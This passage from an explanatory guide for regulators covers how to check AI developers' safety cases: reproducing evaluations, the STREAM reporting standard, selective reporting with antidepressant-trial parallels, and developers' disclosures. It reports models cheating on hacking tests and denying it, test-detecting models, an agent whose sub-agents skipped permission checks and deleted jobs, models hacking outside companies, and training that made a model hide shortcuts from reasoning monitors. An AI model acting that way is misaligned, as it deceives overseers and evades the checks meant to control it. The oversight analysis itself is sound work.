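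A countercase for Heron would start from the claim that Heron will enable ordinary criminals to break into corporate networks. The writer might use the same 100 failed attempts and point out that the practice network was better defended than a typical small company's. They might add that Heron writes convincing emails, and that tricking one employee is often easier than defeating a firewall. Good answers from the developer would make the safety case stronger. If nobody at the company can write a countercase that takes more than five minutes to answer, either Heron is very safe or nobody made a serious attempt to write one.

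Developers can fake this too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) mentions "confidence-inflating" defeaters, presumably feeble objections that authors include because they are easy to answer. The paper recommends recording how likely and how serious each objection is. For every objection dismissed, it also recommends a written reason and the assumptions behind it, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. An official short of time could begin with the serious objections that the developer dismissed in the fewest words.

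*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* presents a worked example that includes weaknesses in its own argument. One objection is that two supporting claims rest on the same testing method, so they are not independent evidence. Another is that a model might use strategies no human would think of, which would make comparison with human ability misleading. The paper also withdraws one step of the argument for lack of evidence.

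Some objections remain open, but the paper cautions that an open objection doesn't mean the case will fail. One is that employees who work with AI agents for a long time may change their behaviour in ways nobody can foresee. The authors rate this objection high and don't believe more evidence or better arguments could resolve it. Heron's developer faces the same uncertainty about its own staff, so if its log shows every objection as resolved, a reviewer should ask the developer how it dealt with this one.

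## Whether outsiders can reproduce the results

Suppose Heron's developer now has a sound argument, and one of the main pieces of evidence for it is that Heron solved only 40% of a set of hacking tasks. The regulator still has only the developer's word for that figure. Whether anyone else can check it depends on what the developer kept and what it will share.

### Three ways to check a figure

People who ask for "reproducible" results can mean three things, each of which requires different materials. They may want to have enough detail to interpret the figure, to run the same test on the same model and get the same answer, or to write a new test of the same ability and see whether the model does about as well.

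| Material | To interpret the result | To repeat the test | To run an independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | The number, the type and an example | All of them | A description good enough for writing new ones |
| Model version | Its name, and which safeguards were on | The identical version | The same model, ideally with and without safeguards |
| Settings | A summary of tools, attempts and time | The exact prompts, software and limits | The outsider's own, at least as strong |
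| Grading rules | What counts as a correct answer | The full answer key and grading instructions | Equivalent rules |
| Human baseline | Who took the test and how they scored | Not needed | New human scores, if the conclusion depends on them |
| Raw outputs | A sample | All of them, to see where two runs diverge | Both sides' outputs, if the scores differ |

Repeating a test is a good way to catch mistakes, such as a wrong answer key, and made-up results, such as a number nobody measured. A regulator can start by asking the developer to repeat its own result. If the team can't find its prompts or say which version of the model it tested, it probably didn't take the test very seriously, though that is not evidence that it lied.

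Repeating a test can't expose a fault in the test itself. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. The cars' software detected the laboratory procedure and cut emissions while it lasted, so any laboratory that repeated the procedure would have got the same low readings. The deception came out after researchers measured the exhaust on the road. An AI model that detects tests poses a similar problem, which only a different kind of test is likely to reveal.

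The two kinds of check also need different margins of error. In April 2026, SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical laboratory work, at least ten times on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. Anyone who repeated those questions on that version should get very close to 52%. With 322 new questions, the choice of questions alone would add a standard error of about 2.8 points (the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 / 322), so an honest outsider could easily get 48% or 56%.

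Someone has to read the model's raw outputs, because a score doesn't show how the model got it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities. It covers what a reader needs to interpret a result, plus some of what an outsider would need to repeat it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

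- how the test relates to a threat
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they got the model to perform
- how the model did
- how people or other comparison points did
- what the developer concluded

A report earns 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. For example, to get half a point on one criterion, the developer must say whether a test score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, the developer must also give the range of scores that would count as such evidence, briefly justify it, and say whether it was set before or after running the test.

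A developer gets credit only for what is in the document itself. For example, a developer that uses a public benchmark but leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them, even if the benchmark's creators published them elsewhere.

STREAM rates the reporting and not the test, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. But the standard is meant to let readers see from the description that the test was useless. It also takes little work to follow. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Even a firm with three testers can't blame a lack of resources for leaving out the number of questions.

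#### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers scored most tests separately, though only one person did the first scoring of the Gemini report. All three then settled disagreements by discussion or, occasionally, by vote. They also invited the companies to object.

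Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly satisfied by at least one report, and eight were fully satisfied by at least one. Individual tests did much worse than this combined result. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of the 22 that applied to its set of long biological questions. Anthropic's best test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

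No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question from any test, fully described how the testers elicited the model's abilities, or specified which results would have changed the conclusion.

All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. They picked reports among the most detailed of spring 2025, so reports from the rest of the industry were probably worse. The scores are well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were getting more detailed.

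Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter. When Reed and colleagues added the human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. (The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison is rough.)

OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to choose one correct answer per question. SecureBio's recommended method requires models to identify every correct answer, and under it o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version may have been too easy to show a difference between the models. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI's choice isn't evidence of bad faith, but someone who read only the report would have wrongly concluded that o3 had made no progress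 on the test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a smaller discrepancy on the same test. After Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. On the old version, Opus 5 had led by 59% to 56%. The update reversed the ranking of the two models, even within a single company, but it didn't change the conclusion, because all four scores are far above the human experts' average of 22.1%. A regulator should worry most about reproducibility where a different result would change the decision.

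### Results with and without safeguards

An outsider's result can also differ from the developer's because one of them tested the model with its safeguards on and the other with them off. A regulator needs both results, because testing without safeguards shows what someone who stole the model could do with it, and testing with them shows how well the safeguards work.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, demonstrated this on four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge by asking chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

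| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A regulator who saw only the middle column would treat GPT-4o and o1 alike, though one of them helped with half of the dangerous requests. A regulator who saw only the right-hand column would judge o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro equally safe, though someone who stole the models would get a good deal more out of o1.

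Outsiders can reproduce results both with and without safeguards only if the developer gives them both versions of the model. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5. This was the right setup for measuring ability, but it left SecureBio unable to draw a clear conclusion about how reliably the model would refuse harmful requests once on sale. GPT-5.4, which SecureBio used for comparison, still had filters running.

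A model can also refuse a task and still earn credit on it. On a task about evading the safety checks on DNA orders, GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of the time, but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway. On one protein design task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned some credit. If a developer scores all such runs as zero and an outsider grades whatever the model wrote, they will get different results from identical outputs.

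For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that it used an earlier version without safeguards for several of its tests on known biological weapons. But the card's summary of findings describes all the evaluations as run on the final version. This looks like a drafting error, though an outsider who wanted to repeat the virology test would have to ask Anthropic which version to use.

### When an outsider gets a different score

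Suppose an outside firm writes 100 hacking tasks of the same kind as the developer's, and Heron solves 55 of them, compared with 40 of the developer's 100.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 0.07, so the gap of 0.15 is about 2.1 standard errors. If Heron were equally good at both sets, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. The 95% range for the true gap is about 1 to 29 percentage points.

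Chance can be a more likely explanation than this calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, the calculation treats every task as independent. If the tasks came in near-identical pairs, each set would effectively contain about 50 tasks, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. Second, even if the tasks are independent and nothing is wrong, an official who compares 20 pairs of scores has about a 50% chance of finding at least one gap as big as the original.

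If chance seems unlikely, the official has several other explanations to check.

| What to check | Innocent explanation | Less innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The developer improved Heron between the two tests | It reported an early version that it knew was weaker |
| Safeguards | A filter blocked some test requests without anyone noticing | The developer left filters on in a test of raw ability |
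| Tools and time | The outsider had newer software | The developer had equally good software and didn't use it |
| Tasks | The outsider's were easier | The developer removed tasks that Heron had solved |
| Grading | The two sides treated partial answers differently | The developer tightened its rules after seeing the scores |
| Number of runs | Each side ran the test once | The developer ran it several times and published the lowest score |
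| Cheating by Heron | The outsider counted cheating as success | The developer dismissed real successes as cheating |

Innocent gaps of this size do happen. On a leaderboard run by Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI for scientists, Gemini 3 Pro averages 40.4% in its basic mode and 56.4% with tools and a high effort setting, although the second figure covers only 14 of the 15 component tests. A filter can cause an even larger gap. *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (Saxton, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5's score on a debugging benchmark fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after Anthropic added a new safety classifier. The classifier sent nine of the twelve tasks to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of those as zero.

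A model can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI says in its August update on GPT-5.6 that its comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions, so they may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch.

The two sides can narrow down the causes fastest by swapping tasks. If Heron solves 55% of the developer's tasks when the outsider runs them, the difference comes from the setup or the grading. If it solves 40%, as it did for the developer, the outsider's tasks were probably easier.

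Swapping also gives stronger evidence for the same amount of work. Suppose both sides have run the developer's 100 tasks. The outsider's setup solves 20 that the developer's failed, and the developer's solves five that the outsider's failed. The gap is still 15 points. If the setups were equally good, those 25 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 20 to 5 would happen only about four times in a thousand.

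How far the official should pursue the matter depends on the threshold. If the developer had said that 80% would be dangerous, both scores are reassuring. If it had said 50%, the outsider's 55% reverses the conclusion. The developer's reaction then also becomes evidence about its good faith, because an honest team will want to see the outsider's transcripts.

### METR's test of Mythos 5.1

Outside checks of frontier models before release are rarely as tidy as this example. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model did not cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and said that METR's external testing was consistent with that conclusion.

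METR agreed with Anthropic on the main point. It thought Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It was more impressed than Anthropic by the model's result on a constrained version of a public contest in training a small language model quickly. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5, which METR read as consistent with an above-trend gain in some of the abilities that matter for AI research, though it added that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model fell short of experts on two tests that needed more judgement, one of open-ended research and one of conceptual argument.

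But METR had not repeated Anthropic's assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with three tests of its own (METR, 2026). It had access to the model for 10 business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR also said it was not trying to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. "Consistent with" is accurate, but a reader could easily think somebody had checked Anthropic's numbers.

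Some of those numbers would be nearly impossible for an outsider to check. In CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and has to diagnose faults that the company's engineers later solved. Nobody without that private data can run the test. Anthropic gave most weight to its staff's daily experience using the model, which an outsider can't repeat either. Independent testing is the only practical way to check evidence like this, and METR's three tests provided a modest check.

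### Tests that are too sensitive to publish

Developers have two good reasons not to publish their tests. A detailed question about modifying a virus can teach a reader something dangerous. And once questions and answers are online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which will then score higher even if their abilities haven't improved.

Both objections apply much more strongly to a whole test than to one question from it. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question with the pathogen, the genetic change and the protocol blacked out. A reader can still see what kind of task it is, how much detail the answer needs, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test.

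These reasons don't justify withholding a test from a regulator either. The EU's AI Office already receives model reports that the public never sees, and it could read a test confidentially or watch the developer run it. Each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, and the office would need biologists who can judge the quality of the questions. Where officials receive only summaries, as in California, they need another arrangement.

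One option is a sealed test set, which an outsider writes, keeps secret and runs on the model so that the developer can't prepare for the questions. But the questions usually pass through the developer's own servers, so the agreement should bar the developer from keeping them, and the outsider should replace them regularly. Replacing them gets expensive as models improve, because the new questions have to be harder. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the tasks weren't hard enough to provide one.

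The other option is attestation, in which an independent body sees the secret material and publishes a statement about it. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold details as sensitive and still get credit for them if it has shown them to such a body and the body vouches for them in the report.

A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a commercial or strategic reason, not a concern about compromising a test or helping terrorists. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they have to rely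 on METR's judgement.

An attestation is worth little unless the attester describes what it did. "We reviewed the methodology" could mean that someone reran 50 tasks and read the transcripts, or that someone attended a presentation. The official should ask what the reviewer did and whether the developer could edit the statement.

A developer may well be right not to publish its hacking tasks. But if it also refuses to show them to the regulator in confidence, to let an outsider run a sealed set, or to let a third party inspect them and report back, the danger of a leak doesn't explain much of its refusal to share.

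## Whether unfavourable results are disclosed

Outsiders can check only the tests they know about. Heron's developer might have run its 100 hacking tasks with three sets of tools, seen Heron solve 40, 44 and 71 of them, and reported only the 40 in its assessment. Anyone who repeated the reported test would get about 40 and feel reassured. Nobody outside the company would know about the 71, which is an unfavourable result, meaning a finding that weakens the developer's claim of safety.

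Selective reporting means choosing what to report after seeing the results. Most of the good evidence on it comes from medicine, where the result a drug company dislikes is a "negative" trial, one that finds no benefit. An AI developer testing for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing, but it has the same reason as the drug company to leave out an unwelcome result.

### How a bad result drops out of a report

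The simplest way to hide an unfavourable result is to leave out the whole test, as with the 71. A developer can also report the test but change which measure it leads with. Suppose the team planned to lead with the share of tasks that Heron solves at least once in five attempts. That share turns out to be 62%, so the team leads with the average success rate of 31% instead.

Managers can change a threshold after seeing a result. If a score of 50% was supposed to trigger new safeguards and Heron scores 55%, they may decide that 60% better reflects the real danger. They could be right, because thresholds are partly guesswork and testers learn as they go. Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons this year, but it disclosed the change, so readers could challenge it. When a developer doesn't disclose such a change, readers see only that the model passed.

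Stopping early is harder to spot. Suppose Heron really succeeds on 20% of its attempts to break into a network, and the developer would find a rate of 10% or less reassuring. If the team makes all 50 attempts it planned, it has about a 5% chance of getting a reassuring rate by luck. If it checks after ten attempts, stops if the rate is reassuring and otherwise carries on to 50, the chance rises to about 39%. The report could truthfully give a success rate of 10% whether or not the team stopped early.

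Unfavourable results can go undisclosed without anyone reporting a false number, and sometimes without anyone planning it. For example, an engineer may suspect a bug and rerun a test after an unfavourable score of 71, but would have no reason to look for a bug after a favourable score of 40.

### Twenty tests and one reassuring result

Suppose Heron can break into networks, and the developer has a test with only a 5% chance of missing this. If the developer runs 20 such tests, and they are independent, the chance that at least one gives false reassurance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

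Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a dangerous model, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding the model safe. A developer that reports only its most reassuring result could clear the model about 64% of the time, while the reader believes the risk of error is 5%. If the developer reported all 20 results, the reader would see on average one pass and 19 failures, and could tell that the pass was probably an error.

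If each test has a 5% chance of giving false reassurance, the chance of at least one false reassurance is 64% with 20 independent tests and about 95% with 60. AI tests are seldom independent, because they often share tasks and software, so the true figure for 20 tests is usually somewhere between 5% and 64%. But a developer can run 20 variants of a test overnight, while a large drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients.

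The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If Heron is harmless and each of 20 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting otherwise, an honest developer will get at least one alarming result about 64% of the time. A regulator that wants to see every result therefore has to accept that some alarming ones will be false. If it rejects every product with an alarming result, developers will find ways to avoid getting or reporting one.

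### Antidepressants in the FDA's files and in the journals

A company must get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. For every trial it intends to use in its application, it must register the trial with the agency and say beforehand exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. It then submits the results, including the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses.

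This gave researchers an almost complete record to compare with the medical journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants, which companies had tested on 12,564 patients in 74 trials.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Journal article agreed | Journal article presented it as a success | No article |
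|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable (12 trials) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24 trials) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Judging by the journal articles, 94% of the trials were successes, but the FDA counted only 51% as successes. In the 11 trials that journals wrongly presented as successes, the primary outcome (the main measure the company had chosen in advance) showed no significant benefit. Nine of those articles omitted that result, and two gave more prominence to a more favourable one.

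In the full data, the drugs beat a placebo by an average of 0.31 standard deviations. Selective reporting made the advantage look about a third larger in the journals, at 0.41.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them. But disorganisation at the companies is very unlikely to explain the missing articles, because it would have affected successful and unsuccessful trials at similar rates. Only one of the 38 positive trials went unpublished, compared with 22 of the other 36. When a developer's records have gaps, a regulator can likewise check whether the missing results are worse than the reported ones.

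#### Four newer drugs

In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the other 15, or 47%, up from 11% for the older drugs (the follow-up counted the older trials slightly differently). The exaggeration of the average benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

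The improvement was uneven. The FDA had seven trials of the drug vilazodone, of which two succeeded and five failed. Only the two successes appeared in journals.

Two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a joint article that pooled their patients. The article also changed the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and its pooled result was statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the trials using the results from the planned method, the combined result was not significant. An AI developer could do the same by merging the results of two hacking tests and changing how it counts attempts that crashed.

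### Naming the main outcome in advance

In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare a trial and the outcomes it will measure before they have results. Leading journals later made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 law made it compulsory for many trials.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

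Because the date and registration coincide exactly, the study can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease may have improved, leaving new drugs less to add. Kaplan and Irvin did check whether later trials more often compared new drugs with existing treatments instead of a placebo, and found that the share using a placebo had barely changed.

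They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary one. If the trials' researchers had been free to pick their main outcome after seeing the results, selective reporting might have made almost half of the later trials look like successes.

#### Nobody compared the plan with the article

Registration doesn't help much unless somebody compares the plan with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in 2015. In 58 of the 67 trials, the reported outcomes didn't match the plan. The articles left out nearly half of the planned secondary outcomes and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial.

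The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received, although all five journals had endorsed the reporting guidelines that these trials broke.

Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge anyone's motives, and they counted a changed outcome as correct if the article declared the change. The figure of 58 out of 67 therefore measures undeclared changes, many of which may have been harmless. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) found a similar problem with the results themselves. Of the late-stage trials they checked, 74% had at least one discrepancy between the register and the journal.

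The COMPare team took between one and seven hours to check each trial. An AI regulator could spend that long on each of the few frontier models released each year, provided there was a plan to check against.

### A reporting law that nobody enforced with fines

The 2007 law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. The rules implementing this requirement began to apply to finished trials in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that results from 4,209 trials were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of these trials on time and 63.8% in total, including late reports.

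More recent figures are not much better. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the site. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said that companies suppress unfavourable results "far too often". Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, a post on a law firm's blog, disagree that suppression is the usual cause of missing results. In their experience, sponsors usually miss deadlines, lose staff, or haven't made anyone responsible for reporting. DeVito and colleagues offer some support for this view. They found that sponsors that ran many trials were much more likely to comply with reporting requirements than those that ran few, and that companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. This is the pattern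 we would expect if the main problem were a shortage of administrators. But a well-staffed company can also hide a bad trial, and a public website shows the same blank entry whether results were hidden or neglected, so only someone who has seen the missing results can tell whether they are worse than the rest.

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, noted this year that the FDA's website showed no such fines in the past five years. By April, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, according to Wicks and Clissold. The agency has continued to send notices slowly since then. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported in November that the latest letters had gone to Duchesnay and Addex.

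It is odd that so few sponsors receive formal notices, because the notices seem to work. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, found that sponsors that received one usually complied. An AI regulator might get a good deal of missing information just by asking for it in writing and setting a deadline.

*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law also exempts many studies, including the earliest drug trials, known as phase 1. The AI equivalent would be a rule that covered the final test before release but not the pilot runs, where a team often first learns what its model can do.

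### What would correspond in AI

Researchers could find the missing antidepressant trials because companies had listed them in advance and the FDA held all the results. The FDA also inspects some of the clinics that run trials, comparing patients' records with what the company submitted.

An AI regulator would need similar things, and current rules supply some of them.

| In drug regulation | AI counterpart | Current rules |
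|---|---|---|
| A list of trials and primary outcomes, filed before the results | A register of planned tests, with the main measure and threshold for each | Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 requires developers to file one |
| Full results and raw data at the FDA | A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Under the Code, signatories report all relevant test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test |
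| A dated record of changes to the trial's plan | A record of each changed threshold, with the reason and the results known at the time | The Code requires a dated changelog for updates to a framework; SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Inspections | Officials or auditors who compare the log with the report | The AI Office can request information or access to a model; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |

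The word "relevant" leaves a signatory some discretion. A team that scored 71 with an experimental set of tools could call that run a pilot and decide it isn't relevant. If the AI Office could see a log of all the runs, it could judge their relevance itself.

The rules on changed thresholds are stronger, but they apply to a company's framework. A developer often sets the pass mark for an individual test in an internal document, and could raise it from 50% to 60% without changing the framework. The record also needs to include the results the team had already seen, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether the team changed the pass mark because of them.

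Developers do parts of this voluntarily. OpenAI publishes warning thresholds for some of its biology tests and explained why it was retiring a flawed protein test. Anthropic published the score with which Opus 4.6 crossed the company's own threshold for AI research. Because readers know only about the cases the companies chose to mention, they can't tell how many others there were. A regulator should ask each developer whether it keeps a complete log of test runs, which test software usually records anyway.

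#### Registering a test after seeing the answer

Copying the drug register exactly would not work, because an AI developer can run tests in secret before registering them. It can run 20 tests on Monday, see which ones Heron passes, and register only those on Tuesday. A drug company can hardly hide a 400-patient trial, since doctors, hospitals and the patients know about it.

One remedy is for developers to register their tests before the model exists. If the developer of Heron files its test plan before it starts training its next model, it can't know which tests that model will pass. It can guess from the current model's results, but new models often perform differently than their developers expect.

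Another check is to compare the log with computing records. Every test uses processor time, which developers generally track closely because it is expensive. If the logged tests add up to 6,000 hours and the safety team used 9,000, an official can ask about the other 3,000. This would miss a small test, such as a short quiz, but omitting long hacking runs with dozens of agents would leave a noticeable gap.

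#### Room for unplanned tests

Testers could fairly object that the best discoveries come from hunches. OpenAI's experts switched to a better-protected target partway through their browser test of Astra, which no plan filed in advance would have included. If regulators accepted only registered tests, safety teams would explore less, and the tests might get worse even though they were better documented.

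When Goldacre and colleagues assessed trials, they accepted changes to outcomes as long as the researchers disclosed them. A developer could likewise run any test, provided the log includes it and the report identifies which results came from planned tests and which from tests added later. Unplanned tests that make a model look more dangerous deserve full weight, since nobody in the company had a motive to seek out such results selectively. An unplanned test that reverses an alarming result needs a closer look.

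### The filters that Anthropic left off

Registers and logs don't exist yet for most AI tests, so regulators often have to judge a developer's openness by what it volunteers. The best recent example is Anthropic's disclosure, in its August 2026 risk report, of an eleven-month gap in the biological weapons filters on its contractor platforms.

According to The Next Web, this went unnoticed for so long because a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts,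 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The report also acknowledges that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of Anthropic's vendors, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. That person's conversations would most likely be among the 378 transcripts that the company set aside as red-teaming. If the 30 randomly sampled transcripts came from that group and none was suspicious, the 95% upper bound is about 34 suspicious transcripts out of the 378. Anthropic can reasonably reply that most of the conversations were short and that building a weapon takes sustained help, but a regulator would still do well to ask someone to read the other 348 transcripts.

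An outsider can find that weakness only because Anthropic published the numbers. A developer that wanted to hide the problem could truthfully have written "we reviewed the affected traffic and found no misuse".

#### Events that left no record

Anthropic's report also includes cases where even an honest company can't say what happened. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blogger's commentary on it, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this because the session wasn't recorded.

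Existing monitoring covers some types of traffic only sparsely. All the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating occurred on a type of traffic where its monitor reads 0.2% of exchanges.

Openness depends on what a company records as well as what it is willing to admit. Anthropic acknowledged this when it wrote that the filter gap made it more likely that the company had similar problems it didn't know about.

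### Google's misapplied penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a mistake the company made in training. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but in one run it accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working out an answer. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

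Google could have reported a success by publishing only the first number. It also published the second, which made the result a warning, because people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning would have missed more of what it did. This is a good example of a developer reporting the measure that made its result look worse.

The admission probably did Google little harm, though. Google used it to explain why it normally does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, so it also supports the company's existing policy. It concerns one training run, and a reader can't tell from it how many other runs went wrong.

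Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the company's name for a published model report, despite promising in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' abilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson said the model had gone through pre-release testing. Google later published a report, but until then the public knew only that test results existed.

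### How far candour about one problem extends

An admission is better evidence of good faith when the developer could have kept quiet. The contractors who used Anthropic's platforms had no obvious way to know that the filters were off, so the company could probably have fixed the problem without telling anyone. Disclosing it also made Anthropic look worse than its rivals, which, according to The Next Web, had published nothing similar about their safeguards.

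The circumstances were different when Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three outside companies. In a letter of 10 August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs. The office pointed out in a later letter that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The hacked companies might also have found traces of the intrusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and reporting what it found, but by then it had less to gain from staying silent.

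American courts sometimes accept a second-hand statement because it damaged the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely invent such things. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that this reasoning covers only the damaging remarks and not the rest of a confession, partly because a liar can mix in embarrassing truths to seem believable.

Regulators can read a risk report in the same way. Anthropic's disclosure of the filter gap is good evidence that it reported that gap honestly, and some evidence that the chapter's writers were trying to find problems. It is much weaker evidence about the chapter on automated research, whose writers may have been different people under different pressures. Mowshowitz thought better of Anthropic after reading the report, but on the presumption that the company was not silently omitting the worst of it.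 Anthropic had asked its own model to review the draft, and it published the model's complaint that the public version completely redacted one of the most informative incidents.

A regulator can test that presumption by choosing for itself which results to check. Suppose a developer logs 200 test runs, and its assessment omits or misstates the results of ten. An official who picks 30 runs from the log at random and compares each with the assessment has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If all 30 match, the developer's admissions elsewhere become more believable. If the official finds an omitted bad result, the next step is to ask for the other 170 runs.

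## Whether the assessment was specific and early enough to affect decisions

Suppose an official has compared all 200 of a developer's logged test runs with its assessment of Heron and found nothing missing. The official then finds that managers approved Heron's release on 3 June, six days before the safety team finished the assessment. The assessment may be honest and complete, but nobody can have used it to decide whether to release Heron.

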